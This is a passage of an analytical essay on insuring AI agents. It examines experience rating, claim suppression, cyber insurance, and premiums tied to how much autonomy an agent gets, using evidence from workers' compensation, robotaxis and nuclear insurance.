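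Employers in North-Picardy did not learn of the change until the second half of 2008. Over the following year, the number of disorders charged to them fell by 15% relative to the other regions, days of absence by 14% and sick pay by 19%. Small and newly created firms, which the change did not affect, showed no such drop, so employers were probably responding to the charge. The effect appeared only in sectors where these disorders are common, such as construction and the food industry.

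Lengagne and Afrite say they cannot tell how employers did it. Employers may have redesigned jobs or helped people back to work sooner, but they may also have discouraged reports or got rid of workers with bad backs. The count also includes only disorders charged to an employer, so an employer that successfully contested a charge would lower the count without preventing anything. A more hopeful possibility is that some employers acted because the charge came with a list of their cases and what each had cost, figures they had never seen before.

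In *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013) studied 21,558 Ontario firms around a sharp increase in experience rating in 2004. Every claim rate they measured fell afterwards, but the declines were part of a longer trend. Some outcomes responded in some periods and not in others, which they take as a sign that firms may have been managing claims and costs.

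Timing also seems to matter. Ontario used retrospective rating, while British Columbia adjusted only future premiums. *A comparative analysis of the financial incentives of two distinct experience-rating programs* (Tompa, McLeod and Mustard, 2016) found that employers' claims responded less in British Columbia, but for longer. The paper advises insurers to allow for the time employers need to improve their practices. An insurer of AI agents would find this advice hard to follow, because a deployer may replace its agent before any improvement affects its premium.

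Dutch evidence on disability insurance is also mixed. According to *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?*, more people entered the disability scheme after the government stopped experience-rating small firms in 2003, but bringing it back in 2008 had no measurable effect. By then employers had to cover sick pay for two years, so they may already have had enough reason to get people back to work. No study before this one had measured whether experience rating led employers to adapt the work itself.

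Together, these studies make it fairly certain that employers react to claims-based premiums, but they are much weaker evidence that workers get hurt less often.

### Claims that nobody files

Claim suppression means pressing or persuading a worker not to report an injury or claim benefits. The Institute for Work & Health (2021), a Canadian research centre, surveyed 699 people in British Columbia who had been hurt or made ill by work in the previous three years. It estimated that suppression affected between 3.7% and 13.0% of them, and considered the lower end more likely.

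The low figure comes from 26 people who lost at least two days of work and did not file a claim because their employer pressed them not to or they feared getting into trouble. The high figure counts everyone whose employer asked them not to report lost time or threatened them over it, including people who filed a claim anyway.

Even on the low figure, suppression could be common enough to produce the whole 8.5% fall in short-term disability claims after 1986. About 187 people in the survey lost two or more days and did claim. If the 26 had also claimed, there would have been 213 claims, so suppression removed about 12% of them. The comparison is rough, because the survey took place three decades after the fall, some of the 26 may not have been entitled to benefits, and some employers would discourage claims even if premiums never changed.

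Most missing claims had other causes. Of the people who lost two or more days and did not claim, 40% didn't know they were entitled or how to apply, and 36% thought it wasn't worth the trouble. Rewarding a clean record may also discourage claims. Among employers that workers in the survey described as suppressing claims, 41% paid bonuses for an accident-free workplace, compared with 6% of the others. A few workers had kept quiet because colleagues were afraid of losing the bonus.

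Suppressing claims is illegal in British Columbia, but the law seems to be rarely enforced. *WorkSafeBC Failures Major Embarrassment Report* (MacLeod, 2025) describes a report by Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of the province's compensation appeal tribunal, who found enforcement "virtually non-existent".

Deployers could hide an agent's failures more easily than employers can hide injuries. An injured worker can see a doctor and file a claim even if the employer objects. If the furniture retailer's agent pays a forged invoice, only the retailer's staff and the fraudster need to know. Under the workers' compensation formula, claiming for that invoice would leave the retailer about $7,000 worse off, so it probably wouldn't report the loss.

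Claim suppression would often look like ordinary bookkeeping. Staff might record wrong refunds as goodwill payments. A manager might blame the forged invoice on the employee who set up the supplier's account, and claim under the firm's crime policy to keep the agent's record clean. Workers' compensation claims in British Columbia have a similar labelling problem. The Institute for Work & Health estimated that 4% to 12% of claims filed there as involving no time off work may have involved time off. A deployer could also delete the agent's logs after 30 days, or pay its operations team a bonus for each quarter without an agent incident.

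An insurer could check for underreporting by comparing the deployer's incident reports with records the deployer does not control, such as payments reversed by its bank. If reported incidents fell by half after a premium increase while reversed payments stayed level, the agent would be no safer. The insurer could also exclude from its formula any incident that the deployer reports promptly and that leads to no payout, so that reporting a near miss does not raise the premium.

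### The pessimistic case from cyber insurance

Insurers can also influence policyholders without relying on claims, by inspecting their systems, requiring safeguards and charging less to firms that have them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers had two decades to do this and mostly failed, only partly because they lacked data.

Cyber insurers had better ways to assess applicants than questionnaires, but an insurer that asked for an intrusive inspection risked losing the customer to one that didn't. Brokers also pressed for a light process. Most premiums were still based on revenue or industry, so a firm that spent money on security saved little on its premium. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that such a firm would reasonably conclude the spending was not worthwhile, since much of the benefit went to the insurer.

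Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked best. But they could reliably limit liability after a breach, for example by having lawyers keep damaging findings out of court. That protects the policyholder and the insurer but does nothing for the people whose data leaked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, using lawyers and symbolic safeguards that reduce liability but leave the systems about as dangerous as before.

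They make an exception for harms that are frequent and hard to hide, such as self-driving car crashes, where insurers could collect enough data to predict losses. Some harms involving the retailer's agent may belong in this group. Forged invoices are frequent across hundreds of shops, but they are easy to hide.

Experience rating seems to avoid one of these problems, because an insurer can count claims without understanding the policyholder's systems. The retailer could choose its own precautions and would pay a lower premium if they worked. But the premium is a useful signal only if the retailer reports its claims and they are frequent enough to reflect its precautions.

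### When insurance could still reduce harm

Trout's reply starts from how careful firms would be without insurance. If they would already take the right amount of care, insurance could only make them more careless. But if they would take too little, an insurer that inspects, advises and prices well may bring them closer to the right amount. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect, and it occurs when the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that cover produces (moral hazard).

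Firms may take too little care for many reasons. They may be unable to pay for the worst harm they could cause, or they may be racing competitors to market. They may share a reputation that one careless firm can ruin for all of them, or expect the government to rescue them. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident and to neglect the risk of rare disasters.

The furniture retailer example illustrates both moral hazard and overconfidence. Suppose the retailer could have a second person approve every change to the agent's refund rules for $20,000 a year, and that this would cut the yearly chance of a bad weekend from one in ten to one in twenty. The table shows what the check would be worth to the retailer each year. In the last column, the insurer gives a discount equal to the $25,000 a year it saves in claims because of the check.

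| | No insurance | Class rate | Experience rating | Class rate with a discount for the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer knows the risk is 1 in 10 | $30,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 | $30,000 |
| Retailer believes it is 1 in 50 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $2,200 | $26,000 |

An uninsured retailer that knows the risk would pay for the check, because its $30,000 benefit exceeds its $20,000 cost. Once insured at the class rate, the retailer bears only $100,000 of the loss and would drop the check. Experience rating adds about $119,000 in later premiums to the retailer's cost of a bad weekend. That restores some of the incentive, but not enough to make the check worth paying for.

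An overconfident retailer would not pay for the check even without insurance, so an insurer could make it safer than it would otherwise be. Experience rating would not do this, because a retailer that underestimates the chance of a bad weekend also underestimates the chance of the surcharge that follows one. A discount works on both retailers because they receive it whether or not anything goes wrong, but the insurer has to verify that the second person actually approves the changes. Schwarcz and Wolff present evidence that cyber insurers often failed at this kind of verification.

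Trout accepts much of this. He agrees that insurers may be unable to judge an AI company's precautions, but points out that they can refuse cover if it lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers now do with multi-factor authentication. He also argues that premiums that rise with the scale of a firm's operations give it a reason to do less of a risky activity, even if they give it no reason to take more care. A retailer that pays 24 cents per transaction might keep its agent away from jobs where it saves only 20 cents. That would reduce harm somewhat, but it would deter safe uses of the agent as readily as dangerous ones.

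The framework is mainly about the companies that develop the most advanced models, and it offers much less hope for small deployers. Insurers spend little effort on small policies, because inspecting a small client costs about as much as inspecting a larger one and protects less money. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. He also cites studies in which insurance for frequent, minor pollution helped a little at best and sometimes made matters worse, while insurance for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

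Experience rating suits small, frequent losses, because an insurer can learn from a policyholder's claims, but Trout expects insurers to reduce harm least for these losses. He expects them to do most about rare and very large losses, through inspections, required safeguards and engineering models, because they cannot wait for claims before acting.

Even there, Trout does not expect good results without government intervention. He and his opponents, Schwarcz and Wolff, welcome California's 2025 law requiring large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff would rely on laws like that instead of liability and insurance. Trout thinks these laws would make insurance work better, because insurers and their clients would be less able to hide evidence and would have more reason to prevent harm.

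### Industries that became safer while insured

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), a shorter reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, supports the hopeful view with history. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers very likely helped, but machines and working practices were also changing for other reasons, and without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to insurers. Experience rating may have contributed little even to that share, because the engineers' advice was a separate service.

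A study of American car insurance, which Trout cites in the longer paper, comes closer to isolating the insurer's own effect on safety. Drivers could let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Those who accepted were already safer drivers, which is a selection effect, but they became about 30% safer once monitored. This is good evidence that monitoring can change how people drive. Because the study concerns monitoring, it supports using an AI agent's logs more than using its claims.

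On cyber insurance, Trout answers that insurers have recently improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and insurers have agreed on certain required controls. He adds that loss ratios across the market are well controlled. This shows that premiums cover claims, but prices rose steeply after the ransomware surge, and higher prices lower the loss ratio even if attacks are just as frequent.

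A gap between the best and worst cyber insurers' loss ratios would be equally hard to interpret. Suppose two insurers' clients suffer the same losses, and each insurer pays an average of $8,000 a year in claims per client. If one charges $20,000 and the other $10,000, their loss ratios are 40% and 80%. An insurer that did pay less in claims might have accepted only well-run firms, covered less of each loss or had a lucky year. To show that an insurer made its clients safer, someone would have to compare similar firms' losses, including the uninsured part, before and after they joined it.

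People often cite anaesthesia as an example of insurance improving safety. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists, a doctors' association, began pooling malpractice claims in the Closed Claims Project, which Trout and colleagues want to copy. Anaesthesia became much safer over the following decades.

The insurers' clearest contribution was their claim files, which no hospital could have assembled alone. At the same time, devices that track a patient's blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide were coming into use, and the society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, before the project's main findings appeared. The case is therefore fair evidence that doctors can learn from pooled claims, but it provides little evidence on whether raising the premium of an anaesthetist with a bad record would have made patients safer. A pool of agent claims could likewise help deployers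 even if no insurer used it to adjust an individual firm's premium.

### A simulated market for AI insurance

No one has yet run a trial in which some deployers of AI agents get insurance and similar ones do not. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates one. Its market has 300 firms in 11 sectors, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop that insures firms the private insurers turn away. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, decides for each firm whether to use AI and buy cover. To generate realistic failures, the researchers ran an AI agent 68,058 times on office tasks such as tidying files and drafting emails, and converted its mistakes into financial losses.

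They ran the market for 300 simulated days, three times with insurance and three times without. With insurance, 84% of firms were using AI at the end, compared with 75% without it. Across the three runs, 4 firms went bankrupt with insurance and 13 without it, or an average of 1.3 and 4.3 per run. The difference is based on few bankruptcies, but one would expect fewer when an insurer pays for large losses.

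The simulation cannot show whether insurance makes firms safer, because Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant. Insured firms never become more careless, and the same underlying failures occur with or without insurance. But about an eighth more firms were using AI at the end with insurance than without it, so if each firm's agent fails as often as before, there will be about an eighth more failures. Fewer firms would go bankrupt from these failures, but customers and other outsiders could suffer more harm in total.

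## The argument for letting premiums decide how much autonomy an agent gets

A deployer decides whether to use an agent and how much the agent may do alone. An autonomy grant is a decision to let an agent take a class of actions without human approval, such as issuing refunds up to $200. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurers can steer AI because vendors need cover to win large contracts and need safeguards to get cover. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout was consulting for it. If the argument is right, insurers could also influence autonomy grants by charging deployers for the extra risk.

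### Three ways to tie autonomy to a premium

An insurer could quote a price for each level of autonomy. Two of the earlier retailers differed only in their checks: the one that had a person check every payment over $5,000 had an expected loss of $30,000, and the one that checked nothing had an expected loss of $94,000. If the insurer adds the same charges as before, cover costs about $74,300 a year with the check and $165,700 without it. A retailer that can do the checking for well under the $91,400 difference will keep the check, while one that would have to spend much more may let the agent make payments unchecked. Each retailer can make this comparison itself, so the insurer does not have to know which choice suits the business.

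The insurer could instead make cover conditional on human approval for named actions. The policy might exclude any payment over $5,000 unless the log shows that an employee approved it. The retailer could still let the agent make such payments alone, but it would bear the whole loss if one went wrong. An insurer can easily check the log for approval after a loss, but the log may not show whether the employee read the invoice before clicking "approve".

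An insurer could also use experience rating in a new way, by letting deployers with clean records give their agents more autonomy. The retailer might start with a $200 refund ceiling and, after a year without a claim, get a $2,000 ceiling for the same premium. But a year of refunds under $200 is poor evidence of how the agent would handle a $1,500 refund. Deployers would also have one more reason to hide incidents, because after a claim they would lose the higher ceiling as well as pay a surcharge.

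### What insurers and brokers do now

Cowbell already considers autonomy, but no insurer is publicly known to list a price for each level of it. Zhu would have underwriters ask what authority the deployer has given the agent, which actions need approval, and which systems the agent can change.

Many insurers are still settling more basic questions. Insurance Journal reported in August 2026 that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies for agents that act alone. Companies are asking whether an agent can count as an attacker under those policies, and who is liable for a loss it causes. In February, Lockton (2026) announced a report in which its reinsurance business and Armilla called for clearer classification of AI risks.

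In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Snape (2026) reported a further warning from Lockton in November. The broker thinks autonomous transactions could change how insurers underwrite and price, as human safeguards become less effective. If Lockton is right, policies that depend on human approval will be the worst affected, because approval gives no protection if the person giving it no longer catches mistakes.

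### Whether autonomy changes the expected loss

The argument for governing autonomy through premiums has four premises:

- autonomy changes the expected loss;
- the insurer can measure the change;
- the party that chooses the autonomy pays the premium;
- the premium reflects all the harm that matters.

Zhu sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy: assistants that only produce text or code, copilots that prepare actions for a person to approve, agents that act alone in digital systems, groups of agents that delegate work to one another, and agents that control physical equipment. Zhu argues that expected loss depends on a system's level, because autonomy should affect both the frequency and the severity of claims. This is very likely true at the lower levels, since a system can't misdirect a payment if it has no ability to send money.

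The level of autonomy still leaves out a lot that affects risk. An agent that edits files on its own may be a small risk if the company keeps every earlier version, because a good backup can reduce the expected loss without any change in autonomy. Xu and colleagues score actions by how irreversible they are, giving a permanent deletion 1, a recoverable deletion 0.7, and a database entry that staff can roll back 0.2. They chose these values by judgement, but the ordering is sensible.

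More autonomy can lower the expected loss if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, so an insurer should not assume that the premium must rise with each level of autonomy.

### When a human review is worth its cost

Xu and colleagues derive a rule for deciding when a person should intervene. For each option b, such as allowing an action, reviewing it or stopping it, they add the expected claim to the cost of the control:

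total cost of b = E[Y_b] + K_b,

where Y_b is the claim that results under option b and K_b is what the control costs. The best option has the lowest total. If the only options are to allow the action or review it, review is at least as good when

E[Y_review] + K_review ≤ E[Y_allow] + K_allow.

Rearranging gives

E[Y_allow − Y_review] ≥ K_review − K_allow.

The left side is the expected claim that review avoids, and the right side is the extra cost of reviewing. Now suppose that an agent makes an error with probability p, that an error costs L on average, that a reviewer catches a share c of errors, and that a review costs k. The deployer should review the action when

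p × c × L ≥ k.

A hypothetical wholesaler's agent makes 500,000 payments a year and gets one in 5,000 wrong. A review costs $5 and catches 75% of errors. For now, the wholesaler's policy has no deductible and covers the whole loss.

| | Large payments | Small payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments a year | 10,000 | 490,000 |
| Average loss from an error | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss per payment | $8.00 | $0.40 |
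| Expected loss that a review avoids | $6.00 | $0.30 |
| Cost of a review | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Yearly result of reviewing them all | $10,000 gain | $2,303,000 loss |

Review pays for itself when the average loss from an error is at least $5 / (0.0002 × 0.75), or about $33,300. Requiring approval for every payment would cost the wholesaler about $2.3 million a year more than it saved. Xu and colleagues likewise argue that fixed lists of dangerous actions work best only if the type of action is enough to tell whether a review is worthwhile.

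The threshold depends heavily on how much a review costs and what share of errors it catches. Xu and colleagues assume that a review costs $20 for read-only work and $220 for financial operations. At $220, the wholesaler's threshold would rise to about $1.5 million. If reviewers checking hundreds of payments a day caught only 25% of errors, a $5 review would be worthwhile only for payments above $100,000.

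The agent would therefore get more autonomy as its reviewers got worse. That makes sense if the only alternative to a poor review is no review. But if human safeguards are weakening, as Lockton warns, the wholesaler should also consider a hard limit on payments or a second check by its bank. It can use the rule to compare those options too.

Insurance complicates the decision by splitting the benefit of a review. Suppose the wholesaler has a $10,000 deductible. Catching a $40,000 error then saves the wholesaler $10,000 and its insurer $30,000. Of the $6.00 that a review saves on average, $1.50 goes to the wholesaler and $4.50 to the insurer, and neither amount covers the $5 cost. Reviewing is worthwhile for the two together, but the wholesaler will do it only if the insurer passes on enough of its saving through a lower premium, which is a good reason to charge less when the agent has less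 autonomy.

### Whether the insurer can measure the change

To price a review correctly, the insurer needs the error rate for the payments under review. The wholesaler's agent makes about 100 errors a year. If the wholesaler finds them all, one year is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about 16% with 90% confidence. But nearly all of those errors involve small payments, which are not worth reviewing. Only about two involve large payments, so if the agent were twice as likely to get a large payment wrong, the wholesaler might take years to notice.

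Comparing claims across deployers does not easily show how much risk autonomy adds, because companies may grant autonomy mainly for easy work or only after installing good safeguards. Agents that act alone could then have fewer claims than supervised agents, even if removing supervision from any particular agent would make it more dangerous.

### Cars, where the price already follows automation

Lemonade, an American insurer, takes 50% off the price of each mile driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, and says prices will fall as the software improves. Tesla gives Lemonade vehicle data that separates the software's driving from the person's, according to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026). In the few states where Lemonade charges by distance, customers pay a base rate and typically a few cents a mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto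 Insurance Review 2026*. At 6 cents a mile, a customer who drives 1,000 miles a month, half of them with the software, would pay $45 in mileage charges instead of $60.

More automation lowers the price of Lemonade's car insurance, whereas Zhu expects it to raise the price of insuring office agents. But ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software* points out that the driver must stay attentive and in control, so the discount does not reward removing human supervision. People may also use the software mostly on easy roads, where they would have had fewer crashes anyway.

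Waymo's robotaxis are a better test because nobody sits at the wheel. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims for these cars with claims for human-driven cars in the same areas. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports that the robotaxis had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, 88% and 92% fewer than the human benchmark. Those percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 claims. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference in injury claims, even though the robotaxis had only two. If their true average were 6.3, a quarter of the human figure, two or fewer claims would occur only about 5% of the time.

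Waymo had an interest in this result, but an independent study supports it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers founded, compared crash rates in four cities. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

Insurers have much better data for these cars than for office agents. A car records its mileage, and a mile means much the same thing for every operator. Operators in the United States must report crashes, and drivers whose cars are damaged by a robotaxi have a strong reason to make a claim. Insurers can also compare the results with a large record of human driving. An insurer of the wholesaler's agent has no agreed unit of exposure, relies on the wholesaler to report errors, and has no comparable record of how often human clerks misdirect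 payments.

Even the car data has gaps. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate reliable crash rates for its competitors. The institute's researchers also had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes, which were duplicates or not true crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

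Jang treats each software release as a change in the insured risk. Using 648 crashes over 116 million miles, Jang gave individual cities' records weights of only 0.12 to 0.46. A low weight can reflect similar risks across cities as well as limited data. But an insurer that wants a rate for one software version in one part of one city soon has too few crashes to work from. The wholesaler's insurer would face the same problem with far less data.

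### Whether the party that chooses the autonomy pays

If the furniture retailer raises its agent's refund ceiling and its premium goes up, the cost falls on the company that made the choice. Whether this happens for harm to outsiders depends on who is liable. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, identify four American liability doctrines that could apply to AI:

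- **Negligence** makes a company pay if it failed to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injury.
- **Products liability** makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product, even if the seller was careful.
- **The abnormally dangerous activities doctrine** makes a company pay for foreseeable harm from unusual activities that remain very risky even with reasonable care.
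- **Respondeat superior** makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Courts could plausibly extend this to AI agents.

The first three fit a refund agent poorly. Its mistakes mostly cost money rather than cause physical injury, a court might treat its software as a service rather than a product, and paying refunds is not an abnormally dangerous activity. But if courts extended respondeat superior to agents, the retailer could have to pay for its agent's wrongs even if it had supervised the agent carefully. It would then have a strong reason to limit what the agent does alone.

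Legal experts differ on who will usually be liable. Li considers it settled that the law attributes AI agents' actions to their owners, because agents are not legal persons. Weil and colleagues expect developers and providers to bear most liability when a system lacks the necessary ability or pursues the wrong goals. They expect users to be liable when they misuse a system, or when they deploy it unreasonably despite knowing its limits. In the Workday hiring case, the court held that both the software company and the employer could be liable, which leaves the question open.

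Contracts often shift the cost of an agent's failure to the deployer. Xu and colleagues note that providers often disclaim consequential damages, the further losses a failure causes, such as lost business after an agent deletes a database. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that companies still deploy many agents under contracts written for passive, predictable software. A business that leaves such a contract unchanged may carry more of the risk than it expects.

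These disclaimers support the case for basing premiums on how much autonomy an agent gets, because they put the cost on the company that chooses the agent's permissions. They do much less to make models safer. Critics of insurance can reasonably object that the disclaimers protect the provider, which is often the only party able to fix the model. The deployer's insurer may also be unable to recover its money from the provider, because it generally has no more rights under the contract than its policyholder had.

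Competition may lead providers to accept more liability. Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out that Microsoft promised in 2023 to cover business customers' copyright liability from its AI tools, and that companies including OpenAI and Adobe made similar promises within months. Covering whatever an agent does with a customer's bank account could cost far more.

Congress could also shift liability towards developers. By early December 2026, members had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As described, the act would help a customer whose bank details the retailer's agent leaked, but the retailer would still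 bear the loss if its agent paid a forged invoice. The act would also give deployers less financial reason to limit autonomy if they could grant broad permissions and leave developers to pay for the harm to third parties.

### Harm that the premium leaves out

Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds a year, worth $20 each. Customers lose $200,000, the retailer keeps the money, and hardly anyone sues over $20. An insurer that looks only at claims will see few and consider the agent safe. The premium also leaves out harm above the policy limit and losses the policy excludes.

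Different policies can exclude different harms. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes insurers separately narrowing their AI cover in cyber, professional, management and employment policies, so that no single policy covers everything. If the retailer's agent can issue refunds and screen job applicants, the premium a cyber insurer charges for its autonomy might not account for the risk of a wrong refund or a discrimination suit.

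Premiums can also exaggerate the harm that autonomy causes. The two retailers' premiums differed by $91,400, but their expected insured losses differed by only $64,000. The gap exists because commission, taxes and profit take 30% of the premium. If checking cost $80,000 a year, a retailer would save money by doing it to get the lower premium, even though it saved the insurer only $64,000 in claims. Checking could still be worthwhile if it also prevented enough uninsured harm, but the premium would have led to the right decision only by coincidence.

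Weil and colleagues recommend strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for some AI harms. They also want compulsory insurance for certain uses and larger punitive damages to address catastrophic risks that insurers cannot cover. These changes would make premiums reflect more of the harm but would not help much with the $20 refunds unless customers could sue together or a regulator acted for them.

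### Competition and yearly renewal

Competition may lead insurers to charge too little for autonomy. An insurer that insisted on human approvals could lose customers to laxer rivals, the same risk that kept cyber insurers from asking for intrusive inspections. Supporters can reply that a lax insurer has to pay the resulting claims, which would soon force it to raise its prices if the losses were frequent, such as errors on small payments. But an insurer covering a loss that happens once in ten years could win customers for a long time before it learned that its prices were too low.

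Car insurers' prices can differ widely even with good data. According to Electrek, Tesla's own insurance gives customers who use Full Self-Driving for at least half of their driving a discount of at most 10%, and only on certain coverages. A Lemonade customer who uses it for exactly half saves 25% on the mileage charge. The policies differ in other ways, so the gap does not prove that either price is wrong. But if insurers of AI agents disagreed this much, deployers that wanted more autonomy would tend to choose the insurer most optimistic about it, and that insurer might be mistaken. A government could reduce the damage by requiring human approval or a hard limit for the most dangerous actions, whatever an insurer was willing to cover.

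A premium that changes once a year is also too slow to control an agent that can issue thousands of wrong refunds in a weekend. Insurers could instead charge for each action the agent takes without approval, much as Lemonade charges drivers by the mile. That would discourage unnecessary autonomy throughout the year, but the charge would still come after the agent had issued the refunds.

Xu and colleagues would have the agent pause during a task, under terms agreed in advance. In their DataSync example, software could stop the agent before any largely irreversible action (0.5 or more on their scale) with an estimated chance of failure above 15%. The agent would stop before the database migration, estimated at 22.6%, and a person could ask for a trial run. A technical rule like this controls individual actions, while the premium is better suited to decisions a deployer makes a few times a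 year, such as which jobs to give its agent and how high to set the payment limit.

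## The argument that experience rating misprices rare systemic failures

Even for decisions a deployer makes only a few times a year, a premium is a poor guide to how much autonomy to give an agent if the premium leaves out the worst thing the agent could do. Critics of claims-based pricing expect this omission for four reasons. Failures that hit many firms at once are so rare that a claims record usually contains none. When a record does contain one, the rating formula gives it little weight. No insurer charges for harm beyond the policy limit, and a firm that couldn't pay for such harm has little reason to fear it. Finally, an insurer that adds a charge for rare failures may lose customers to rivals that don't.

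### What a formula does with a disaster

An insurer would need about 6,000 independent agent-years without a loss to show that the yearly risk is below 1 in 2,000. Agents that share a model cannot provide this evidence because their losses are not independent. Experience rating does not solve the problem, since it only applies discounts and surcharges to the class rate. If insurers base that rate on past claims and the class has never had a shared failure, the rate probably leaves out that risk and is too low.

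McClure's *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* describes the plan that American nuclear insurers adopted in 1972 for damage to the reactors themselves, which had to account for a disaster that had never happened. The insurance pools had earned about $47 million in premiums since 1959, and their largest loss was about $3.5million, but many policies had limits of $100 million. The actuaries split each loss much as NCCI does, here at $5 million, and gave the amount above that a weight of only about 10%. All reactor owners got the same adjustment, because rating each one separately would have made prices either swing widely or hardly respond to losses.

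The table shows how losses in 1972 would have changed everyone's rate. In every row except the last, losses below $5 million are assumed to match expectations.

| Losses in 1972 | Change in the rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing above $5 million | −5% |
| One loss of $25 million | −0.2% |
| One loss of $50 million | +6.0% |
| Smaller losses totalling $12 million | +12.7% |

Giving a large claim little weight does no harm if the rate already includes a sensible charge for such claims. In nuclear insurance, smaller losses totaling $12 million would have raised rates twice as much as a single loss of $50 million, which seems to support the critics. But the actuaries had also set aside half of all expected losses for the part of any accident above $5 million. Data on large fires suggested a smaller share, but the engineers and underwriters chose the larger one because contamination could make a nuclear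 accident so much worse.

The more serious weakness was that the charge shrank as long as there were no large losses. McClure expected the discount to reach about 16% by 1975 and over 30% by 1979 under those conditions. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid its operator $300 million for the damage, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. That was more than six times all the premiums the pools had earned by the end of 1971. If the plan ran as McClure expected, owners were getting their largest discount when the accident happened.

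The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told a senator that the pools would sell at most $300 million in coverage for one site. The clean-up cost about $973 million.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. A court can order it to pay in full, but nobody can collect more than the firm has, so any liability beyond that amount doesn't deter it.

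A hypothetical payroll company pays wages on behalf of thousands of employers. Letting its agent send payments without approval would save $200,000 a year in staff time and add $80,000 to its premium. It would also create a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that the agent sends $500 million of other people's wages to fraudsters. The company's policy limit is $10 million.

| | Yearly amount |
| --- | --- |
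| Staff time saved | +$200,000 |
| Extra premium | −$80,000 |
| Gain after paying the premium | +$120,000 |
| Expected harm above the limit ($490 million × 1/2,000) | −$245,000 |
| Result once that harm is counted | −$125,000 |

Only $5,000 of the extra premium covers the disaster, because the insurer pays at most $10 million toward it. No premium includes the other $245,000 of expected loss. If the company has $30 million in assets, it would lose those too, so it bears $15,000 of that expected loss. The company is still $105,000 a year better off, while its customers and their workers bear the remaining $230,000.

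The same gap discourages precautions. A safeguard that halved the chance of the disaster would prevent an average of $125,000 of harm a year, but it would save the company only $7,500 and the insurer $2,500, so the two together would not pay $20,000 for it. A later surcharge would not help either, because a bankrupt company pays no more premiums.

Whether the payroll company should let its agent send payments alone depends on a probability that nobody can estimate from claims. The choice breaks even for everyone at about 1 in 4,100, so the company is right if the true chance is 1 in 5,000.

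Large developers can pay for more harm than their insurers will cover. CSIS reports that OpenAI is insured for up to roughly $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. But even a large developer might be unable to pay for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars.

This part of the argument is the hardest to answer, but it isn't specific to experience rating. A premium based on tests or engineering would also reflect losses only up to the policy limit.

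### Why the cheapest insurer may be the most mistaken

Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year and would use up a policy's full $100 million limit. The expected cost of covering it is $50,000 a year. Three insurers estimate the chance at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and each charges its own expected cost. The buyer takes the lowest quote, $25,000, which is half the true expected cost. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who underestimated the cost the most. The winning insurer has a 99.5% chance of going ten years without a loss that would reveal its error, and its more careful rivals lose business during that time.

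Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that insurers tend to charge extra for uncertain risks, probably to protect themselves from the winner's curse, in which the insurer that most underestimates a risk tends to win the business. He expects the same curse among AI developers, since the most successful are likely to be those that most underestimate the dangers.

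Regulators can limit the damage by making every insurer hold capital against the same disaster. European capital rules require life insurers to do this for pandemics. Trout reports that life insurers, who had modelled pandemics for years, got through COVID-19 fairly well, but property insurers took heavy losses on business interruption policies. Many thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them.

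### Hurricanes before Andrew and terrorism before 2001

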